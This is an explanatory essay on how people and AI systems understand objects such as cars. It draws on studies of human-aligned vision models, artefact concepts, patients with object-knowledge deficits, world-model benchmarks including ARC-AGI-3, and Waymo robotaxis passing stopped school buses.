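Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a paper in *Nature*, tried to correct this by training on human choices. THINGS has too few different pictures to retrain a large network directly. The network would fit those pictures too closely and lose much of what it had learned before. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

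1. They kept a large vision model fixed and trained a small adapter on top of it to predict the choices in THINGS. This "teacher" matched 61.7% of the choices in the test data, where the variation between people limits any model to about 66.7%.
2. The teacher then judged millions of new triplets drawn from a million ImageNet pictures.
3. Other networks, the "students", learned to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

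The team collected new human choices at three levels to test the students. The table shows how often the networks chose what most people chose.

| Kind of triplet | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

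The students improved most on broad distinctions, where the weakest network had been barely better than guessing. They could match the majority answer more often than people agreed with each other, because a majority is easier to match than a single person. Their uncertainty also became more human, as its correlation with how long people took to make a broad choice rose from little or none before training to about 0.5 afterwards.

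Before training, one network placed lizards close to plants and fruit with a similar texture, colour or background. After training, it placed them near other animals. The teacher's adapter could only reweight and mix numbers that the original model already produced, so the model must already have had much of the information about such broad categories but given it too little weight. The training also made the students better at learning categories from a single example of each in 32 of 40 tests.

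On triplets where a trained and an untrained network disagreed, every participant agreed more often with the trained one. This is perhaps the best evidence that the students moved towards human criteria, because cases picked for disagreement, like the tilted cars, are more informative than a high average score.

However, people's judgements of similarity change with context, so there is no single fixed set for a network to learn. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. People who judged the three in relation to a picture of a deer picked the canoe, because the other two pictures show animals. Letting the model's similarities shift with the context picture improved its predictions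 by up to 15%, and it also helped networks that Muttenthaler's team had already trained on human judgements.

#### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers often adjust a network's numbers to fit human choices, much as the teacher's adapter does, before they compare it with other networks. Avitan and Golan tested whether the network that wins such a comparison is the one most like a person. They fitted 20 networks to the THINGS choices. With the most flexible fitting, several came close to the limit set by human variation, and none was significantly better than all the rest.

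They then replaced the people with one of the networks, which produced artificial choices about as variable as human ones. They fitted all 20 networks, including that one, to these choices from scratch. The network that produced the choices should have predicted them best, but it did so less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices, less than half of the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. One network, a version of CLIP, repeatedly predicted the choices best when another network had produced them.

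The fitting caused much of the confusion because it pulled quite different networks towards the same pattern of answers. Less flexible fitting made the source easier to identify but predicted human choices less well. The exact percentages depend on the 20 networks chosen. A real comparison with people is harder in one important respect, because the human visual system isn't among the candidates. The teacher's 61.7% is therefore good evidence that it predicts human choices, but much weaker evidence that it arrives at them as people do.

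### The car in the noise

All these tests compare answers and leave the criterion people use unknown. Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014), in *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, tried to measure that criterion directly, with a method adapted from psychology. They generated 150,000 sets of random numbers and treated each as a description of a picture, in one version as a HOG description and in another as the output of a late layer of a neural network. A program turned each set into a picture, and online workers said whether they saw a car in it.

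None of the pictures contained a car. By chance, though, some had slightly stronger edges where a roof would be, or a darker patch where a road would be, and workers said "car" a little more often for these. The researchers averaged the descriptions of the pictures that workers had called cars and subtracted the average of the rest:

template = average of "car" noise − average of "not car" noise

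Features that didn't affect the answers cancelled out, leaving the ones that did. When turned back into a picture, the template showed a blurry vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky.

Vondrick and colleagues then used the template to classify real photographs, although it had been made without any pictures of cars. In the neural network version, its average precision for cars was 27.5%, compared with 7.3% by chance, and many of the images it mistook for cars were buses. So the template captured something that helps to recognise cars, which seems to include the road. Some of the road and sky may have come from the program that turns descriptions into pictures, which tends to fill in likely surroundings.

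This kind of template is a weighted sum, like an edge-direction classifier, so it can't express a rule such as "wheels, but only if they are below the windows". It also depends on who judged the images. When workers looked for sports balls in the same kind of noise, the template from workers in India showed a red ball, the colour of a cricket ball, and the one from workers in the United States showed a brown or orange ball.

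## What people know when they know what a car is

The template from the noise experiment shows roughly what people expect a car to look like. Most people who know what a car is also know much more, such as what it is for, how to open its doors, and that it may roll downhill if the brake is off. These are different abilities, and some people have lost one but kept others.

### Seven kinds of knowledge

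The table divides the knowledge into seven kinds and gives a question about a car for each.

| Kind of knowledge | Question |
|---|---|
| Appearance | Is it red or green? |
| Parts and their arrangement | Is there a spare wheel under the boot floor? |
| Function | Could it take four people and a cello to the airport? |
| Manipulation | Which pedal slows it down, and which foot should press it? |
| Physical behaviour | Will it slide on this bend if the road freezes? |
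| The maker's purpose | Did somebody build it for driving, or as a film prop? |
| Social rules | May a fifteen-year-old drive it here, and who goes first at the crossroads? |

Edge directions may help a program guess some of the answers, since large cars usually hold more luggage. But they don't determine any of the answers, because two photographs could have the same edge directions and different correct answers. For example, one car may have a spare wheel while another of the same model doesn't, and the legal driving age depends on the country.

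Knowing an object's function is easy to confuse with knowing how to manipulate it. Collette, Bonnotte and colleagues (2016), in *The Development of Object Function and Manipulation Knowledge*, use the example of a key, whose function is to open or close a door. Manipulation knowledge is knowing to hold the key between thumb and index finger, put it in the lock and turn it. A knife and scissors share a function but need different movements, while a key and a screwdriver need similar movements for different purposes. In the same way, a child can know what a car is for without knowing how to drive it.

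Collette and colleagues tested both kinds of knowledge in 51 children aged eight to ten and 17 adults. They flashed a picture of one object for 90 milliseconds and then asked participants to name another. Adults named the second object faster if it had the same function as the first, but children did not. Eight-year-olds were faster if the two objects needed the same movement, and this effect shrank by age ten. The children surely knew what scissors are for, but the experiment measured which knowledge comes to mind without effort, and that seems to change with age.

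### Henhouses, cakes and missing wheels

An artefact is an object that people make for a purpose, such as a car or a teapot. Several psychologists, including Paul Bloom, have proposed that the maker's purpose determines what kind of artefact something is. Kelemen and Carey (2007) defend a version of this view in *The Essence of Artifacts*. They call it the design stance, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They argue that people explain an object's form, its possible uses and its kind by the function its designer intended. A coffee mug can also hold pencils, but it has a closed bottom and an open top because somebody designed it to hold coffee.

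Several studies of adults support this. People judged an umbrella-like object to be a lampshade if its maker had intended it as one. They also denied that a paper object was a shower cap, although it had the right shape. In *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, Matan and Carey (2001) described an object made for tea but now used for watering flowers, and adults tended to call it a teapot.

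By the same reasoning, a car is still a car when a farmer keeps hens in it. The philosopher Koslicki objects that the practices of later users can sometimes override the maker's intention. If every farm in a district kept hens in old cars, and the local scrapyards sold old cars only for that purpose, "henhouse" might become the better word for them.

Whether a car without wheels is still a car probably depends on why it has none. *How Children And Adults Name Broken Objects* (Kemler Nelson, Herron and Morris, 2002) compared broken objects with objects that seemed useless by design. Ten-year-olds and adults were more willing to call the broken ones by the category name. A car whose wheels have been stolen should therefore count as a car, while a steel sculpture of a car with no place for an axle may not. The simplified car detector from InceptionV1, which needs both windows and wheels, would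 output 0 for both.

A toy car looks and rolls like a car, while a car-shaped cake only looks like one. On the design stance neither is a car, because somebody made the toy for play and the cake for eating. Yet people call both "a car". Bloom and Markson, in *Intention and analogy in children's naming of pictorial representations*, discuss the similar case of children who call a statue of a clothespin "a clothespin". The children might be naming anything with the right shape, or they might be using the shape as a clue to what the statue represents and naming that. Bloom and Markson found that when three- and four-year-olds made a drawing that could be a lollipop or a balloon, they named it according to what they had meant to draw, which supports the second explanation. Someone who calls the cake "a car" knows that it has no engine, but the word alone doesn't show that they know this.

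### Rubber sweaters and unmanned boats

If function defined a category, the category would include everything with that function and nothing else. Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested both claims. They asked people to describe what common artefacts are for, in enough detail to tell each one from similar things. Other participants checked whether these descriptions, and separate descriptions of appearance, brought the right object to mind. Twelve categories passed both checks.

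In the first experiment, Malt and Johnson kept each object's function and changed its appearance, but only in ways that still let it do its job. For "sweater", they described a rubber garment with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves, which people wear over a shirt for warmth. Forty people rated whether each object belonged to the category, from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"), with 4 for "can't decide". Objects with a normal appearance averaged 6.58 and the strange ones 4.35. Five of the twelve strange objects scored below 4, so the right function was not always enough for people to place an object in the category.

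The second experiment kept the appearance the same and changed the function. For "boat", 56 people read about a wedge-shaped thing with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides. The table shows the four purposes it could have, with the average rating for each type of purpose across all twelve categories.

| Type of purpose | Example for "boat" | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Carrying people over water for work or recreation | 6.54 |
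| Related | Holding dangerous criminals offshore | 5.17 |
| Bizarre | Sheltering and moving marine animals | 4.67 |
| Normal function ruled out | Collecting sea life, with no people allowed on board | 4.14 |

Seven of the twelve objects stayed above the midpoint even when the description ruled out their normal function. Malt and Johnson concluded that function is neither sufficient nor necessary for membership. But an average of 4.14 is very close to "can't decide", so people were mostly unwilling to exclude these objects rather than sure that they belonged.

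A critic could also say that the stated function of a boat was too narrow, since an unmanned research vessel still carries things across water. Malt and Johnson reply that a function broad enough to include every such case would also fit rafts and life preservers, so it would no longer distinguish boats from other things.

Kelemen and Carey answer a later version of the study, in which people denied that a rubber sphere pulled by dolphins was a boat. They suspect that the participants didn't believe anyone would design a boat like that when better designs exist. They think people infer function from form as well as form from function, and settle on whatever explains the object best. This could also account for the sailing ship without passengers, because a sail and an anchor suggest that the maker wanted something that sails. But this explanation makes the design stance hard to refute, since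 any surprising rating could come from disbelief in the stated purpose. Researchers could check for such disbelief by asking participants what they thought the maker intended.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Malt and Johnson tested whether function clearly separates the members of a category from everything else. Kelemen and Carey say that intended function matters because it helps people make sense of everything else they know about an object, and they say explicitly that it is not a definition. People could use function in this way without having a rule that decides every case.

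#### What children know first

Children learn the word "car" long before they reason about designers. Kelemen and Carey conclude that the design stance develops mostly between the ages of four and six. After seeing an adult use a new tool once, two-year-olds treat it as the tool for that job, but they may also count a vase as a glass if somebody drinks from it.

In one of Matan and Carey's stories, a character makes an object to eat dinner from, but another character throws it around in a park before anyone has eaten from it. Six-year-olds, like adults, decided whether it was a plate or a frisbee by what its maker had intended. Four-year-olds did little or no better than chance on such stories. In other experiments, four- and five-year-olds favoured the intended purpose, so the exact age at which children start to judge this way is uncertain.

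Older children don't always group things by function either. In *Spontaneous categorization of tools based on observation in children and chimpanzees*, Gruber, Frick and colleagues (2019) showed children aged 7 to 11 how a hammer and a pizza slicer could each open a box. The experimenter also touched the box with a stick and a wedge, which did nothing. The participants then chose which of two objects went with a third. About 40% of the children paired the tools with each other and the useless objects with each other, and so did one of six chimpanzees. Most rounds of the game rewarded matching identical objects, so many of the other children may have understood what the tools did but not thought it relevant.

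### Affordances

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for an action that an object makes possible for a particular agent. An affordance depends on the agent's body as well as the object. An adult can sit on a car's back seat and a hen can roost on it, but only the adult can open the door with the handle. An affordance may also have nothing to do with the object's intended function. Someone can stand on a car's roof to reach a window, although no designer intended this, and a hen can roost in the car without knowing who made it or why. Gibson argued that people can often see what they can do with an object without first identifying it.

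Infants are sensitive to some affordances. Kelemen and Carey cite studies in which eight-month-olds took an object's width into account when judging whether it would fit inside another. Children between one and three consider shape, length and rigidity when they choose a tool for pushing, pulling or crushing.

Affordances guide only part of what people do with familiar things. *When objects lose their meaning* describes patients who were losing their knowledge of what objects are. An object's structure affords some aspects of its use, as a jug's handle affords gripping, and these aspects survived relatively well. But the patients' overall success in using objects was not related to the measures of affordance, and depended a good deal on how familiar the objects were. Much of driving also depends on familiarity, since the shape of the pedals doesn't show which one is the brake.

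### Patients who lose one ability and keep another

In *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge*, Garcea, Dombovy and Mahon (2013) tested Case AA, a 47-year-old man whose left brain hemisphere had been damaged by a stroke. They compared him with six healthy men of similar age and education and, for the naming tasks, with published results from larger groups.

| Task | Case AA | Healthy people |
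|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures of vehicles | 83% | 85% |
| Naming pictures of tools | 87% | 92% |
| Matching objects by function | 87% | 89% |
| Using real objects | 94% | 99% |
| Miming their use on request | 87% | 98% |
| Questions about precise use | 47% | 93% |
| Explaining their function aloud | 47% | 98% |
| Naming actions in pictures | 36% | 85% |

He did about as well as the others on the matching task, where he might have to decide whether pliers or a knife went with scissors. When he mimed using a tool, he nearly always chose the right kind of action but often got the position or path of his hand wrong. Weakness doesn't explain this, because he could salute or wave goodbye almost perfectly with the same hand. When he had to name actions, he often named the object instead, for example "spray bottle" for squirting, even after repeated reminders.

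Some psychologists think that people understand a hammer by re-enacting the experience of using one in the brain's movement system. Case AA is evidence against strong forms of this theory, since he had lost much of his knowledge of actions but still recognised tools. *Gesturing and Naming*, an experiment with healthy people, also provides evidence against them. Participants learned to associate colours with gestures, then saw objects in colours whose gestures matched or conflicted with the way people use those objects. The colour strongly affected how participants gestured an object's use, but not how they named it.

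It is harder to say whether Case AA's knowledge of functions was intact. Garcea and colleagues explain "precise use" in two ways. Their description of the test suggests questions about goals, such as whether a hammer is for nailing, separating or cutting, but their later example is about movements, such as whether one swings, throws or drops it. If the questions were about goals, Case AA had lost a good part of his knowledge of functions. He also scored only 73% on broader questions about function, which the healthy men all answered correctly. The matching task may just have been easier, since it offered two choices and required no words.

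A patient may fail one task and pass another only because the first is harder, so researchers look for a double dissociation, in which one patient fails task A but not task B and another fails B but not A. Collette and colleagues report that Buxbaum and Saffran found this pattern for knowledge of function and manipulation. Patients with apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement, still knew what objects were for but not how to handle them, while patients without apraxia showed the reverse.

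#### Sorting without naming

*Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia* (Veronelli, Bonandrini and colleagues, 2024) describes an 81-year-old woman who had trouble naming things she saw. She could name 12 of 25 real objects by sight and 22 by touch. She could also name 36 of 38 things from spoken definitions, so she had not lost the words. Although she often couldn't name what she saw, she sorted all 32 pictures correctly into categories the researchers supplied. She called an old telephone token a "pencil sharpener of the past", which suggests that she recognised it as something out of date.

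Other tests make it less certain how much she understood from sight. When she had to pick the picture that belonged with another, she scored 35 out of 52 on one test and 41 out of 76 on a second, where guessing would give about half. The stroke had left her blind in the right side of her visual field, and she chose the left picture too often, which may explain some of these errors. But she could mime how to use only 7 of 15 objects when she saw them, compared with all 15 when she heard their names. Sorting pictures into given categories, as a car-bike classifier does, probably takes less knowledge than showing how to use the objects in them.

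#### Tools nobody has seen before

People can often work out how to use an unfamiliar tool from its look and feel and some basic physics. *Effects of left ventro-dorsal stream stimulation on novel tool use* calls this mechanical problem-solving. This ability might explain why some patients with severe loss of object knowledge reportedly still used many real objects properly. *What and How* (Hodges, Spatt and Patterson, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 1999) examined this question and presented evidence that object knowledge and mechanical problem-solving are separable in the brain.

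A review, *Physical understanding in neurodegenerative diseases* (2022), supports one direction of this split. Patients with semantic dementia, who gradually lose their knowledge of what words and things mean, have difficulty with familiar tools but perform normally on tests of physical understanding. The opposite direction is less clear. Patients with Alzheimer's disease do badly on mechanical problems, but probably not because they have lost physical understanding. The patients in *When objects lose their meaning* did well on mechanical problems but showed very little sign of using this skill with real objects. Mechanical reasoning therefore probably doesn't explain most of what such patients can still do.

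In *Relationship between Object-Related Gestures and the Fractionated Object Knowledge System*, Bartolo, Daumüller and colleagues (2007) found a double dissociation in which some patients could solve mechanical problems but not use several objects together, and others showed the reverse. A person might work out how an unknown hook could lift something and still be unable to use a familiar set of tools.

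These abilities are not completely independent, however. According to *Tool use disorders after left brain damage*, miming, using familiar tools and solving mechanical problems seem to share at least one mechanism, perhaps the retrieval of mechanical knowledge. A commentary on *Effects of dividing attention on memory for declarative and procedural aspects* goes further, suggesting that people may reason out how to use even a hammer. Stored movements can't help with a completely new tool, yet patients' success with new tools is closely related to their success with familiar ones. If people do reason this way, part of what the table of questions lists as manipulation knowledge is really knowledge of physical behaviour.

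"Knowing what a car is" therefore involves several abilities that healthy adults usually have together but that can fail separately, at least in part. Nobody has shown such separate failures for each of the seven kinds. Most of the tests given to patients used small tools and household objects, and none covered licences or right of way.

### Using things without explaining them

Case AA could explain the function of fewer than half of the objects he held, but he scored 94% for using them. The researchers marked each attempt on 15 separate aspects, so the score doesn't mean he used 94% of the objects flawlessly. His speech was fluent but sparse, which may have made explaining harder. Collette and colleagues mention a clearer example, a patient who correctly showed how to use a key while calling it a screwdriver.

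Healthy people also use many things they can't explain. Plenty of good drivers have only a vague idea of what a gearbox does, and few could say how they recognise a car. To turn left at speed, a cyclist first steers slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Most cyclists do this without noticing.

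## What current AI systems know about objects and their use

A large language model has never ridden a bicycle, but it can explain why a cyclist steers right to go left. It learned the explanation from text people wrote. What an AI system can do with a car depends on whether it learned from text about cars, video of moving cars, or moving things itself.

### One photograph, four kinds of system

Take a photograph of a small hatchback parked on a steep street, facing downhill, with its tailgate open.

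| System | What it learns from | A request about the photograph | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-bike classifier | Labelled pictures | Is it a car or a bike? | A label |
| Vision-language model | Pictures and text | Would a cello fit in the back? | Words |
| Video world model | Video, sometimes with a record of actions | What happens if someone releases the handbrake? | Predicted video, or a numerical summary of it |
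| Robot model | Pictures, text and recorded robot movements | Close the tailgate | Movements |

A typical vision-language model cuts the photograph into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, of the same kind that it uses for words. It then produces an answer word by word. During training, a program adjusts the weights to make

log P(w₁ | picture) + log P(w₂ | picture, w₁) + …

as large as possible, where w₁, w₂ and so on are the words that a person actually wrote about the picture. The model also learns from a great deal of text without pictures, and this is where most of its information about handbrakes, cellos and driving licences comes from. It can therefore attempt questions about all seven kinds of knowledge in the previous section.

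However, a system may answer correctly without using the photograph. If the question is whether four people could ride in the car, "yes" is correct for nearly every hatchback. A tester can check whether the system used the photograph by asking again without it, or with a picture of the same car with the rear seats removed.

A video world model learns by predicting parts of a video that it has not seen. Some of these models generate the missing pixels. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) instead predicts a numerical summary z of what the video shows, so it need not guess unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf. Its developers first trained it on more than a million hours of video. They then used about 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that also takes an action a into account:

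predicted z(next) = f(z(now), a)

To reach a goal, the program tries many sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. It carries out the first action, observes the result and repeats the calculation. A classifier can't plan this way because it can't represent actions.

Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) is a vision-language model that outputs robot movements as strings of numbers, much as it outputs words. Acting on an object can also provide information that a photograph doesn't contain. For example, a robot could push a parked car to find out whether the handbrake is on.

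### Finding a use for an object

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2020) tested physical common sense with written questions. One example is whether someone without a brush should apply eyeshadow with a cotton swab or a toothpick. People were right about 95% of the time and the best language models of that year about 77%. The answer depends on softness, which the question doesn't mention, but it may also have appeared in beauty advice in a model's training text. A written test can't distinguish very well between reasoning about softness and recalling that advice, and it doesn't show whether the model could guide a hand.

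RT-2 came closer to testing knowledge of how objects are used. When its developers asked for something that could serve as an improvised hammer, it picked up a rock. Its robot recordings contained no such task, so the idea that a rock can work as a hammer must have come from text and pictures on the web. Its physical skills were still limited to those in the recordings. In the terms of the previous section, the model gained function knowledge from the web but not manipulation knowledge.

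V-JEPA 2 controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. This is good evidence that knowledge from video can support action in a new place, although putting a cup on a table requires much less knowledge than using a corkscrew.

### Possible and impossible events

*IntPhys 2* (2025) is a test of intuitive physics, the everyday expectations about objects that people begin to form in early childhood. It covers four principles:

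- Permanence means that an object doesn't cease to exist when something hides it.
- Immutability means that it doesn't change its shape or colour for no reason.
- Spatio-temporal continuity means that it doesn't jump from one place to another.
- Solidity means that it doesn't pass through other objects.

The videos are computer-generated and show possible and impossible events. For example, a car drives behind a wall, and the wall then falls over to reveal an empty street, which violates object permanence. A model that predicts video can be tested without words by measuring how far each video departs from its predictions. The impossible video should depart further than the possible one. Most models scored around 50%, the same as guessing, while people were nearly always right.

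A vision-language model, which has to answer in words, may fail for a reason that has little to do with physics. Many process only a few frames per second, so they could miss the moment when an object vanishes.

Physics-IQ (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests models by giving them the beginning of a film of a real event and having them continue it. The events involve solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. A score of 100 means the continuation matches the real film as closely as two films of the same event match each other. The best model scored about 30. The models that made the most realistic-looking videos were not the ones that got the physics right.

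The scores on both tests show that a model can produce or describe convincing video without reliably predicting where a hidden object has gone. The scores date from 2025, and developers have since released many newer models, so the scores don't measure how well the video models of late 2026 perform.

### Learning the rules by acting

A model may answer a question about handbrakes because thousands of people have written about them. ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, removes most of the help that such writing gives. It puts a system into small turn-based games without instructions. The system has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

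Before the launch, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of them. The foundation counts actions as well as solved levels, and compares a system's count with that of the median person who completed the level. A system that tries everything until something works therefore scores poorly even if it eventually succeeds.

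When the test appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored near zero. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* lists 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had also made the most human-like errors when naming silhouettes, but it did not learn like a human on this test.

#### The dispute about memory

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI objected that the official setup had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that keeps the reasoning and condenses older parts of the conversation. ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for all companies to make the comparison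 fair.

It now reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it can also use its provider's methods for keeping earlier reasoning.

| | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100%, along with 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The 70.3% is also an ARC Prize figure, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Another new model, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, scored only 2.55% in the same month.

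Both columns measure something real, but the adapted score better shows whether such a system can learn how an unknown environment works. The standard score also depends on how well the model predicts which information it will need later. A person who forgot her reasoning after each move and had only her notes would probably also do worse at an unfamiliar game.

#### What Astra wrote down

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes, written in a shorthand it invented for each game, help explain how. One entry records how to lengthen and shorten a set of coloured mechanisms, and in what order. In another setup that let it run programs, the model built a solver for a maze game, adding rules for combat and then for moving guards. It also wrote a separate program that compared its predictions with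 what happened on the screen.

This is stronger evidence of a world model than a high score alone, because people can read the rules and check them against the game. Testers can also see the system correct a rule after a wrong prediction, which is much of what a person does with an unfamiliar machine.

ARC Prize says the result is not proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed goals and are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Roads are less predictable, and it is too dangerous for a driver to learn about ice by trial and error.

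### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Astra's rules are in its notes, but most networks that predict well have no such record. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained one such network on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, which he described as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

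F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover, so Vafa and colleagues tested the network on a new task. They trained it a little further on 1% of the true forces on planets in our solar system and had it predict the rest. A few examples should have been enough if the network had already learned something like Newton's law, but its predictions were poor.

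They then trained it to predict forces in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. In five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which does not even contain the distance. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time. So the search method worked, and the trouble lay with the network or with what it had learned from.

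The team found something similar in networks that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. When they trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right. It had learned enough about the board for the task it was originally trained on. Similarly, an edge-direction sorter can tell cars from bikes by roof lines alone.

#### How the network received the positions

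In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trace much of the failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of random numbers, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Even after training, the network's internal map was too distorted to give reliable distances, so it could hardly find a law that depends on them.

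Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors now built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, so they added noise during training to make the network correct such errors. It then predicted well, but it still did not work like Newton. What it contained depended on how many past positions it could use:

| Positions available | How well the network's numbers give the force (R²) | How well they give the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
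|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A little mathematics makes this less surprising. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

A network given only two of a planet's positions has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given 100 positions can instead extend the curve of the planet's path, and this gave better long-range predictions because noise in any one position mattered less. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour the method that explains less about why the planet moves as it does.

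The later paper shows that such networks can represent forces when their design favours this. Liu and colleagues looked for forces inside the two-position network but did not train it on a new task, so the paper doesn't show that the network would have passed Vafa's test. A network can also represent a quantity without using it.

The original force test has another weakness. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. A network could model the orbits perfectly and still be unable to work out the force for a new planet. This can explain some of the errors, but probably not why three of the five formulas left out the distance.

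For cars, the same difference would matter on a frozen road. The braking distance at speed v is roughly

distance = v² ÷ (2 × μ × g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the grip between tyre and road. A video model that had seen only dry roads could learn how distance grows with speed without representing grip at all. If ice reduced the grip to a seventh, the car would need seven times the distance, and nothing in the model's experience would lead it to predict that.

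### Defining a concept and applying it

Language models can state Newton's law and describe how ice affects braking. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis and colleagues, examines whether they can use what they state. The title refers to Potemkin villages, the fake housefronts that Catherine the Great's minister supposedly put up to impress her.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a teacher can test a concept with a few "keystone questions" because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways. Somebody who answers those questions correctly has usually understood the concept. If a model can misunderstand it in ways that no person would, the model may answer every question correctly and still lack the concept, so an exam that works for people is not a valid test for the model.

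"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said the word didn't rhyme. Across literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, the models in the study gave correct definitions about 94% of the time but failed much more often when they had to recognise, produce or edit examples.

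People also show gaps between defining something and applying it. Students often recite a rule and then break it, and Case AA, the stroke patient in the previous section, had the reverse gap, since he could use objects whose function he couldn't explain. The argument therefore depends on how much the models' mistakes differ from human ones. The rhyme example is especially weak evidence, because language models receive text in chunks of letters and never hear it. A person deaf from birth might also define a rhyme correctly and choose a bad one.

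Still, it is strange that the model defined the word correctly, used it wrongly and then recognized the mistake. A lack of hearing doesn't explain why it caught the mistake only afterwards. The model may have produced the word without checking it. Many newer models work through a problem before they answer, which gives them a chance to check.

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra wrote down rules for games it had never seen and then acted on them efficiently. This does not retest poems or game theory, but it makes it hard to argue that language models in general can only define concepts and not apply them.

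### Why robotaxis passed stopped school buses

A driver has to recognize things, predict what will happen, know the rules and act, all at once. In the United States, when a school bus is picking up or dropping off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and other drivers generally have to stop and wait. From September 2025, driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, repeatedly drove past such buses.

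In Atlanta on 22 September, a Waymo robotaxi came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the taxi first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children who were getting off. Waymo said that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position (*Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*). If so, the car lacked information that a careful driver might have inferred from the stopped school bus and the children on the road.

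#### The cause that Waymo gave

Waymo gave the fullest explanation in its submission for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a rule for keeping out of the way of certain vehicles, including public and school buses. In August 2025 the company released a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With this method, the software sometimes classified a taxi that was already stopping or waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another vehicle with priority, and the taxi drove on to clear the way.

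On this account, the taxi identified a school bus, at least well enough to begin yielding to it. The software then wrongly predicted that the waiting bus was about to leave, and put the duty not to block it ahead of the duty to wait. A better car-or-bus classifier would not have prevented this.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles so that it no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The update also included other improvements around school buses that the report does not describe. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the earlier behaviour and no collisions.

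#### The incidents after the fix

On 20 November, the school district of Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. Its lawyers complained in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five of these happened after Waymo's 5 November letter about the update. In one, a taxi drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the taxis in these five cases may not yet have had the new software, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

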